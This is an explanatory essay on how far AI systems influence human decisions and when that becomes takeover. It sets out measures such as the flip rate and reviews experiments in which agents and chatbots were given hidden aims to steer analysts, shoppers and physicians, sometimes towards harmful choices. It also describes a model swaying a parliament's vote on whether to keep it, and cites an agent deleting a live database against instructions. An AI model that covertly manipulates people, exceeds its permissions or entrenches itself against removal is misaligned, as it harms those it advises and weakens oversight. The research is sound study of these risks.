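A route planner affects an enormous number of choices, and drivers usually follow its directions, but its influence is far from a takeover. Drivers can still take a different route. Residents who dislike the traffic can also ask the council to close their street to cars, and if the council agrees, the planner will have to send drivers elsewhere.

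The ministries are harder to judge. Suppose the government makes 1,000 major decisions a year, the model advises on 800 of them, and its advice changes the chance of a given choice by 10 percentage points. About 80 decisions a year then turn out differently. If the model's leanings follow no pattern, many of these changes will offset one another and the country's overall direction will stay roughly the same. If it favours central over local government whenever the arguments are close, then after five years about 400 decisions will have moved power to central government, though no single minister will have seen anything more than a slightly persuasive memo.

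People can contest this only if they notice it. In the forum discussion of what taking over the world would mean, one contributor argued that an AI could take over with few people realising if it controlled the information they saw and advised on every decision they made. The contributor would become suspicious if high-ranking people suddenly stopped making terrible decisions, but most voters would welcome that change, which makes it an awkward warning sign. In the 25/75 world people can still vote and protest, but they would be protesting against the supporters of A, who aren't the ones deciding.

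Reversibility separates heavy use of AI from a lasting loss of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. Delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, because people may keep the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A ministry that drafts its budget with an AI model could test its dependence by writing next year's budget without it. If the result was only late and a bit worse, the ministry could still stop using the model. If nobody knew how to begin, the ministry's formal right to overrule the model would give it much less control than it seemed to.

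A single score that added up all six dimensions would therefore be misleading, because influence over a very high share of decisions can be harmless when people can easily say no, and even a modest effect can be dangerous when they can't. On this view, the ministries have not lost control as long as objections to the model's advice still change decisions. The AI in the 25/75 world has taken over public spending, because it decides every result and nobody can find or remove it, but whether it has taken over the world depends on how much else it decides.

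### Where to draw the line

Treating takeover as a matter of degree could make the word meaningless. If any influence counts as partial takeover, then so does an assistant's suggestion to have soup for dinner. People who heard the word used this way often enough would stop taking it seriously, even when the danger was real.

The related term "loss of control" already has this problem. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called it "poorly defined to date". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) warns that vague definitions encourage "crying wolf" and compares two prominent definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That arguably covers a coding agent that deleted a live database after its user had told it not to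 change anything. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", a standard the database incident falls well short of.

The objection is a good reason to use the word "takeover" carefully, but we can still measure degrees of influence. Height also comes in degrees, yet we call only very tall people giants. Influence and control can likewise be graded from the soup to the 25/75 world, with "takeover" reserved for the high end, where AI control decides important outcomes and people can no longer effectively contest or undo it. An AI that has made striped emojis popular does not have that kind of control, and "partial value takeover" is too strong a name for its influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly grades how far a person is disempowered in a single conversation, and does not treat every change in behaviour as a loss of power.

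Another objection is that any line near the top would be arbitrary. If an AI that decides 80% of a country's major questions has taken over, it seems silly to say that one deciding 79% has not. Stix and colleagues tried to draw lines between degrees of loss of control, and they say that none of their boundaries is exact. They reviewed 130 works, found 12 scenarios concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, and sorted these by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. They classify an event as "deviation" if it causes less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they adapted from a United States government assessment of national risks. The next category is "bounded" loss of control, which people could still contain at great cost. The most extreme is "strict" loss of control, such as human extinction.

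An inexact boundary can still be useful. Speed limits are somewhat arbitrary, but they help separate safe driving from dangerous driving. The $1.4 billion line, however, is based on the wrong measure for this purpose. Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for severity and persistence, so their scale can't show a case that does little damage but is almost impossible to reverse. If proposals A and B cost the same, the 25/75 world would register as no loss. They also left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain.

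At least one non-arbitrary threshold is the point at which an AI's influence extends to the decision about whether to keep using it. Suppose 60% of a parliament would vote to stop using the model that advises its ministries. The ministries ask the model to assess what this would cost, as they do with every proposal, and its report persuades a quarter of those members to change their minds. Support falls to 45%, and the model stays. The report may have been accurate, and dropping the model may have been a bad idea, but the parliament can no longer find that out without relying on the model. A later vote would run into the same difficulty. An AI that changes 10% of decisions, including the decision about whether to keep it, may be closer to a takeover than one that changes half of all decisions but that people could still vote out.

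## How can influence on a single decision be measured?

In most experiments on advice, a person gives an answer, sees what an advisor recommends, and answers again. Researchers call this a judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes a version in which the judge is a human and the advisor is an AI.

Suppose the manager who buys cardboard boxes has to choose between two suppliers 100 times in a year, and writes down her choice each time before she asks the AI. The AI recommends the same supplier 60 times, and she keeps those choices. In the other 40 cases, she switches to the AI's choice 10 times. Her agreement rate, the share of her final choices that match the AI's advice, is 70%. This overstates the AI's influence, because she would have made 60 of those 70 choices anyway.

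The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which a person moves to the AI's side. It leaves out those 60, so here it is 10 out of 40, or 25%. Even this rate can exaggerate the AI's influence, because people who look at a hard choice twice sometimes change their minds without any advice. Researchers therefore need to know how often people switch when nobody has disagreed with them.

For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice. Suppose the manager first estimates that she needs 100 pallets of boxes, the AI advises 140, and she orders 130. Then

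$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}} = \frac{130 - 100}{140 - 100} = 0.75.$$

She moved three-quarters of the way towards the advice. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she moved halfway towards it, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had advised 101 and she had ordered 104 because a colleague mentioned a new customer, the weight would be 4, although the advice hardly mattered. If the AI had advised 100, the same as her first estimate, the formula would divide by zero.

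The switch rate and the weight of advice can be calculated only if people give an answer before they see the AI's advice. Outside the laboratory, people often ask the AI because they haven't decided yet. Committing to an answer first may also make people more attached to it, so these experiments could underestimate how much the same people would follow an AI at work.

### Relying too much and too little

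These measures show how much people follow advice, but not whether they should. To judge that, researchers compare the advice with the correct answer. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

Suppose the manager later learns which supplier was better in each of her 40 disagreements with the AI. The AI was right 24 times and she was right 16 times. She switched to the AI's choice in 7 of the 24 cases where it was right, and under-relied on it in the other 17 by keeping her own choice. She over-relied on it in 3 of the 16 cases where it was wrong, by switching to the worse supplier. Her switch rate of 25% doesn't show that she made 20 mistakes, or that 17 of them came from trusting the AI too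 little.

She chose the better supplier in 20 of the 40 cases, and would have done so in 24 if she had always deferred to the AI. Raees and Papangelis would still not call constant deference appropriate, because a person who accepts all of the AI's advice is merely complying. Such a person might not notice if the AI got worse.

Reliance on an AI is behaviour, so researchers have to measure it by watching what people do. Asking people how much they trust the AI measures an attitude, and Raees and Papangelis note that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it.

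People can give AI advice too much weight or too little. In *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), people who were given wrong advice on difficult questions became less accurate and more confident. *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (DIW Berlin, 2026) covers an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners judged the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis persuaded them less than an equally good rapid test did. The doctors may have given the AI too little weight, or the rapid test too much.

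Agents make reliance harder to observe because a person can delegate a whole task instead of asking for a single answer. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) studied 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise more often left parts unfinished so that they could break the task down and check the agent's output.

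All of these judgments depend on having a correct answer, and many important decisions don't have one. For example, an analyst could reasonably define a farm's productivity as its crop per hectare or its crop per dollar spent. Since neither definition is incorrect, an analyst who always adopts the AI's choice isn't over-relying on it by these standards, and one who always rejects it isn't under-relying. Yet the AI may have determined all of the first analyst's choices and none of the second's.

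### Letting a coin decide what the AI recommends

Researchers can solve this problem by randomising the AI's lean, which is the option it favours when more than one answer is defensible. For each person, they toss a coin to decide whether the AI argues for crop per hectare or crop per dollar.

This works because nothing about the person can affect the coin. Suppose 90% of analysts prefer crop per hectare and ignore the AI. When the AI leans towards hectares, 90% of them will seem to follow it, and when it leans towards dollars, only 10% will. The average is 50%, and it would still be 50% if the analysts' preferences were split 70 to 30. If people side with the AI reliably more than half the time, the AI must be influencing their decisions.

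The flip rate measures how much. It is the change in the chance of choosing an option when the AI's lean switches from the other option to that one:

$$\text{flip rate} = P(\text{A} \mid \text{AI leans to A}) - P(\text{A} \mid \text{AI leans to B}).$$

This is Dahl's subtraction, except that the comparison is with the opposite recommendation instead of no recommendation. The method also avoids the ethical problem of measuring over-reliance in real work, which would require researchers to give some people bad advice. When both options are defensible, nobody gets worse advice than anyone else.

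### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, so they provide little evidence about people whose job is to exercise judgment. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested professionals in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial published in October 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Their 50 participants practiced causal inference, which means using data to work out whether one thing caused another.

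The most detailed account of the task is 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光* (2026). Each participating analyst advised a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members, about 40% of whom had signed up. The cooperative's board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4% and end it otherwise, but had not defined productivity. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, and had to make four choices before they could estimate the service's effect.

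For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to bring up that option when the choice arose and to make the best honest case for it. It was not allowed to invent data or hide unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it.

The analysts chose the option the agent leaned toward 86% of the time. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options they faced, and 新智元 gives the rate for each choice. The flip rates in the last column are derived from those rates, assuming analysts were equally willing to follow the agent in either direction.

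| Choice | Options | Followed the lean | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop per hectare, or crop per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or bigger producers count for more | 90% | 80 points |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare farms directly and adjust for their differences | 82% | 64 points |
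| Farms covered | Only those that signed up, or the whole membership | 81% | 62 points |

The analysts may have resisted more on the method of comparison because they specialise in methods. But with only 50 people, the gap between 92% and 82% is just five analysts.

Over all four choices, analysts chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent leaned towards it and about 14% of the time when the agent leaned the other way. The difference, 72 percentage points, is the flip rate, or the effect of switching the lean. Its 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in a small sample, ran from 60 to 83 points.

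If no analyst chose an option because the agent leaned against it, the 72 points mean that 72 of every 100 choices would have gone whichever way the agent leaned. The analysts would have made the other 28 the same way regardless, and the agent's lean matched half of those, or 14, by chance. In total, 86 choices matched the agent's lean. 新智元 wrongly counted those 14 as the agent's influence when it claimed in a headline that AI controlled 86% of top experts' key decisions.

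The 72-point flip rate compares agents that lean opposite ways, so it doesn't show how much either one changed decisions compared with having no AI. If 60% of analysts would have chosen crop per hectare by themselves, an agent leaning that way would have raised the figure by 26 points, to 86%, and an agent leaning the other way would have lowered it by 46 points, to 14%. Measuring how the 72 points divide between the two agents would require a group without AI.

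### Analysts who had already made up their minds

In 38 cases, an analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view. Analysts then switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect at 53 percentage points (the gap differs slightly from 60 minus 6 because of rounding), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 6% shows how often these analysts changed their minds when the agent had given them no reason to, a baseline that an ordinary switch rate lacks.

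One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code for it, then argued for a different option on two choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

The 50 analysts made 200 choices, and they had taken a side before hearing from the agent in only about a fifth of them. An experiment that measured only switching would have missed the rest, where the agent had the least opposition. In 39% of the choices, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*). The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option.

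The flip rate can't distinguish persuasion from deference. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open which of them moved the analysts, and both probably happened.

### The final recommendation

The agent also had a randomly assigned lean on whether the board should extend or end the service, which had a weaker effect. 新智元 reports that 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069. If the lean made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. With about 25 analysts under each lean, 17 points is roughly four people, so the trial is too small to establish or rule out an effect of this size.

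The agent's lean also made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but the evidence for this effect is even weaker (p = 0.110).

By the time the analysts made their recommendation, they had an estimate, and the board had already told them how to act on it. An analyst who found a 6% improvement had little reason to recommend ending the service, whatever the agent preferred. But each of the earlier choices could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold, so it would be wrong to conclude that the analysts kept control of the recommendation.

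Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore checked whether the leans on the four earlier choices could predict the recommendation. Among analysts who recommended either extending or ending the service, the leans alone predicted the answer 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, measuring only the final decision can miss most of an AI's influence on it. It could similarly miss the AI's influence on the manager who approves one of three suppliers from the AI's shortlist.

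### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their choices accurately, but 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Cornelißen adds that nobody suspected the agent's position had been set in advance.

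Some commentators went too far in taking this as evidence that the AI had planted ideas in people's minds. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and a reason for measuring crop per hectare is just as good if it came from an agent. People who use an argument they learned from a textbook don't usually cite the textbook. Those who felt that the recommendation was their own were also partly right, since the agent's direct effect on it was small.

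A supervisor could not have detected the agent's influence by reading the answers, and the analysts' confidence ratings would not have helped. Analysts who had followed every lean rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, and those who had resisted at least once averaged 73. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't give a complete picture of its influence, which matters to any organisation that treats a signature as proof of independent judgment.

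IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that none of the analysts' research experience, education, self-rated skill or trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. In Iqbal's study, by contrast, experts more often resisted the temptation to delegate. Both samples are small, but the tasks may explain the difference. An expert who checks an agent's work can find an invalid solution, but checking doesn't help in the same way with a defensible option, because there is no error to find.

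### The analysts who worked without AI

Eleven other analysts did the same task without the agent. According to 新智元, reviewers who did not know which analyses had involved AI found serious flaws in the method or code of 6 of these 11 analyses (55%), compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent (6%). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance, even in groups this small. But the 11 had chosen to work without AI, so the two groups may have differed from the start. For example, people who avoid coding agents might be less practised at this kind of programming or less interested in finishing quickly. The comparison suggests that the agent prevented mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence than the results based on coin flips.

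If the agent really did prevent mistakes, banning it would protect the analysts' independence but leave the board with reports that were wrong half the time. The agent could instead keep helping with code without arguing for only one side of a choice. Cornelißen reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest having agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view first. A developer could test either idea by repeating the trial with the changed agent and measuring how far the flip rate fell below 72 points.

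### How far the result carries

The cooperative was fictional and its data were synthetic, so no farmer would lose a service because of an analyst's recommendation. The analysts knew their methods but were new to the subject. An agricultural economist who had spent years on such programmes would probably have firmer views about what productivity means. Cornelißen also notes that just under a third of the participants had two years' experience or less in analysis, so calling them all "experts" overstates the experience of some.

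The sample of 50 is large enough to show that the agent had a big effect on the four choices, since even the lower end of the confidence interval is 60 points. But it is too small to answer the questions about the final recommendation or to show which kinds of analyst best resist the agent's influence.

Herdagdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, which stops researchers from choosing their tests after seeing the results. Cornelißen reports that they registered it only after the first 17 participants had started, so early results could in principle have influenced the plan. This is a reason for caution about the borderline findings, but it could hardly have produced a 72-point effect on choices that a coin flip had set.

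A more important limit is that the agent was instructed to take a side. The 72 points measure the influence of an agent that argues honestly for one option. An ordinary assistant might lay out both options, or mention its preference only when asked, so everyday influence could be lower.

The trial also had no group in which a human colleague took the agent's place. Cornelißen compares the result to anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. The first figure people hear tends to pull their later judgments towards it. In 77% of the choices, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. A confident colleague who always spoke first might have moved the analysts nearly as much, in which case the agent's influence would still be real but of a familiar kind.

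### Does it matter who settles a near-tie?

Both options in each of these choices were defensible, so the analysts may have lost nothing by taking the agent's suggestions. Doing so was not a mistake, and they could use the time they saved to check the results. Without an agent, they might have followed a former supervisor's habit or the method in the last paper they read, and neither is obviously a better guide than a well-argued recommendation. This argument is convincing for many small choices, and an analyst who settled every one of them personally would get very little done.

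But two options can both be defensible and still lead to different conclusions. Counting every farm equally shows how the service affects a typical member, while giving bigger producers more weight shows how it affects the cooperative's total crop. If the service helps small farms a lot and large ones hardly at all, counting farms equally makes it look better. The choice depends partly on whose interests the cooperative should serve, and the board would probably have wanted to make it themselves. Instead, the agent's lean determined the choice for most of the analysts, and a reviewer looking for errors would have found none because both options were defensible.

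Near-ties also matter more when they are all decided the same way, as with the ministries that share one model. The trial used coin flips to prevent this, but ordinary agents have no such safeguard. Cornelißen reports that when Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

Suppose analysts are evenly split on each of the four choices, and two teams study the cooperative independently. They will make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If both teams use an agent with the same preferences, and each follows it on 86% of choices, they will match on all four about 33% of the time. The board might take their agreement as confirmation, even though it came largely from one model's preferences. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of this kind of false consensus and were also concerned about AI safety reviews, where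 people may use a model to help judge whether models are safe.

An analyst can find out whether a particular set of near-ties matters by running the analysis with every combination of options. Turner wants to be able to explain, before signing an analysis, how its conclusions might change under the alternatives. Four choices with two options each give 16 versions of the cooperative's analysis, which an agent can run in minutes. If the service improves productivity by more than 4% in every version, the recommendation doesn't depend on who made the choices. If it does so in only nine versions, the board should know that before it votes.

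## How far can AI move people when it is set to steer them?

The coding agent that moved analysts by 72 points had to argue honestly, and every option it favoured was defensible. An AI with a hidden aim could push people towards options that are bad for them. Since 2025, several teams have told chatbots to do this, or to persuade people of a political position, and measured how much people's choices or views changed.

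### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave each of 233 people one of three advisers, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral adviser had instructions to serve the user. The second had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user ended up preferring one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. The third had the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. All three also received the participant's personality traits, taken from a questionnaire.

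Each participant made three imaginary decisions, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a fight with a close friend. For example, someone choosing a fitness tracker saw one that met the stated needs and budget, one that was suspiciously cheap with almost no reviews, one that was far too expensive, and one whose subscription fees would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated all four options, talked with the adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

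| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to a bad option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved to a bad option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Called the adviser helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the adviser helpful, emotional problems | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |

More than a quarter of the purchase decisions got worse even with an adviser meant to help, so the hidden aim accounts for about 33 of the 61 points. The version of the study published in PNAS in September 2026 has somewhat different estimates. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the shift in that version is up to 38 points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

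Sabour and colleagues also counted a switch from one bad option to another as a move to a bad option, so the percentages overstate how often the AI talked people out of a good choice. The ratings are not affected by this problem. For purchases, the neutral adviser raised the average rating of the best option from 6.2 to 7.2 out of 10, while the adviser with a hidden aim lowered it from 6.4 to 5.8.

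Adding manipulation tactics hardly changed how many people the adviser moved, which suggests that a capable model given only a goal can work out how to steer people. For purchases, the tactics may have made the adviser easier to detect. Twenty-nine percent of the people who met the adviser with tactics mentioned, unprompted, that it seemed to have an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the adviser that had only the hidden aim. Most people in both groups still called their adviser helpful, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys would probably miss the problem.

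The participants in this experiment spent no money and were acting for an imaginary shopper whose needs they had just read about. People buying a tracker for themselves might take more notice of the missing reviews.

### Doctors who decide for themselves

Professionals have more knowledge to help them resist being steered. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) asked 225 physicians working in neurocritical care, from 42 countries, to diagnose and treat anonymised cases from their field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions without knowing it. The model steered them towards the correct decision under one set and towards a harmful decision under the other. A panel of experts had chosen both decisions in advance.

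The physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time when the AI steered them correctly and 49% of the time when it steered them towards harm. Their rate of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made at least one harmful decision when steered towards harm, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two physicians in the whole study said they suspected systematic steering.

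Like a flip rate, the 47-point difference doesn't show how many harmful decisions the physicians would have made alone. They were also working on written cases, without a patient whose condition might have contradicted the AI. Still, they had the final say on every decision, so the result is evidence against the idea that giving a qualified person the final say is enough of a safeguard.

### Losing the option of saying "I don't know"

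People who admit they don't know an answer are hard to mislead. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice removes this protection. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always decline to answer. The AI was not given a hidden aim, but the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong.

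In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask the AI. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on screen without anyone asking for it, as AI answers now do above many search results.

Having an answer to copy also made people more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it. Yet people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right when no money was at stake, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so some of those with AI must have given up answers that they could have got right alone.

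People might have given doubtful answers to the film questions because a wrong answer carried no penalty. Three of the experiments therefore paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. This made people more careful. In the first of the three, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and the share they got right rose from 10% to 17%. When the researchers reminded people of the payment before every question, those with access to AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%.

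But 8% is still far below the 41% of people who declined under the same payments without AI. Answering instead of declining cost people money in the first paid experiment, where someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. People with AI were right 17% of the time, declined 2% of the time and were wrong 81% of the time, which works out to a loss of about 6 cents a question. People without AI were right 33% of the time and wrong 46% of the time, and lost about 1 cent a question.

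Payment helped because it made people use judgment they already had, so Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to suspend judgment and leaves their ability intact. They don't know whether the effect would be as large with an AI that is usually right. Stronger models they checked often answered most of the film questions correctly. An AI with a good record would do less damage on an average question, but people would have even less reason to suspend judgment when it was wrong.

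### Changing political opinions

Much larger experiments have tested whether chatbots can change political views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved participants 11.8 points further towards its side than the control group moved.

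An average like this does not measure how many people changed their minds. A shift of 12 points could mean that everyone became slightly more favourable, or that one person in eight changed completely while the rest did not change at all.

The experiments also tested several explanations of what makes a model persuasive:

- Size mattered somewhat. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points.
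- The training that developers do afterwards could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.
- A small model that can run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9 when a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made it about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.
- Telling the model about the person added only 0.4 points, despite widespread fear of messages tailored to each voter. These models knew a few facts about a stranger, however, and an assistant that has read someone's messages for years might do better.

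Models were most persuasive when told to argue with facts and evidence. They moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values did less well. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Views of presidential candidates moved by less than the 11.8 points above, probably because most Americans had already heard a great deal about both candidates. For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same day, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. The American presidential experiment had more than 2,000 participants. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping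 Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is still more than Lin and colleagues would expect from a traditional video advert.

### Faster than any human

A persuasive chatbot is a new kind of danger only if it persuades better or more cheaply than professional persuaders do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, and AI moved people 4.6 points more than that. None of the 275 humans in the paper's first two studies did reliably better than the AI.

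The AI's advantage came from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did as well as debaters who had spent eight hours training against it.

This makes it hard to say whether AI persuasion is the rational kind. The AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds, which is faster than anyone can check them. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants' sense of whether their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. Still, offering people facts they can check sounds better than flattering them, and people may well come away knowing more.

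### The case that the danger is overstated

Many researchers who study persuasion expect AI persuasion to matter much less outside the laboratory. Political campaigns have spent heavily on changing minds, usually with little effect. People tend to notice weak arguments, and most pay little attention to politics. These researchers also object that the experiments measure opinions instead of actions, pay people to listen, and leave out the other side's arguments, and that the effects fade.

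#### Opinions and actions

Someone can agree that nuclear weapons should be banned without doing anything about it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on a separate website, using their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. It also slightly increased how much of a cash bonus people gave to the organisation behind the petition.

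The sceptics were right that opinions are a poor guide to actions. Across 15 versions of the AI in the first study, how far a version changed people's opinions did not correlate with how many signatures it won. Arguing with facts about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective of eight ways to win signatures, though it still added 16 points. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. Getting them to sign still counts as influence in Dahl's sense.

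Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also compared the AI with professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

In another donation experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), Cheung had people discuss a donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. Participants rated the chatbots as more convincing and trustworthy than the humans, but all three groups gave about the same amount. The most likely explanation is that Cheung's chatbots were advisers, while those in the other experiments were instructed to raise money. An adviser that encourages one person to give and another to save could change both decisions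 without changing the average. The result shows that people can find an AI convincing without being moved in any particular direction, so ratings of persuasiveness are not reliable evidence of influence.

Signing a petition takes little effort, and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs little. None of these experiments measured actual votes. Lin and colleagues asked people what they thought of the candidates and how they intended to vote.

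#### Who would listen?

This complaint is the hardest to answer, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of it. Their participants were paid. Suppose a campaign's chatbot moves people by 10 points, but only one voter in 200 will talk to it for ten minutes. The average voter then moves by 0.05 points, and the campaign might do better with a mediocre advert that everyone sees. Nature Asia (2025) noted that participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it was unclear whether the results would carry over to real politics.

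An assistant doesn't have this problem, because people come to it. The manager who wants cardboard boxes has already started the conversation, and the physicians in Barrit's experiment were using the AI to do their work. An AI can also influence people who aren't talking to it. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which a writing tool suggested biased words as people wrote about public issues. Their opinions moved towards the bias in the suggestions. More than 2,500 people took part, and warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

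So the complaint is much stronger against fears about campaign chatbots than against fears about assistants. A political party would struggle to get ten minutes with each of a million voters, but the developer of a popular assistant already has that much of its users' time, although they spend most of it on everyday tasks such as recipes and emails.

#### Rival messages

If both parties in an election have equally persuasive chatbots, their efforts might cancel out. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. The extra belief disappeared after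 a correction.

The correction worked because the researchers gave it to everyone the AI had misled. Voters in a national election will hear from the other side without seeking it out. But a shopper whose assistant hides its aim has no reason to look for a second opinion, and no rival shop can see the conversation and respond. Even between two campaigns, messages cancel out only if they are about equally strong. If an AI moves people 13 points one way and a canvasser moves them 7 points back, the AI still has a net effect of 6 points, assuming the effects simply subtract.

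Costello and colleagues also found a simpler remedy. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information made it far worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. The instruction protects people only as long as whoever controls the AI chooses to keep it.

#### How long it lasts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the election experiments, Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. Some people had expected the effects to vanish within days. Their persistence also makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

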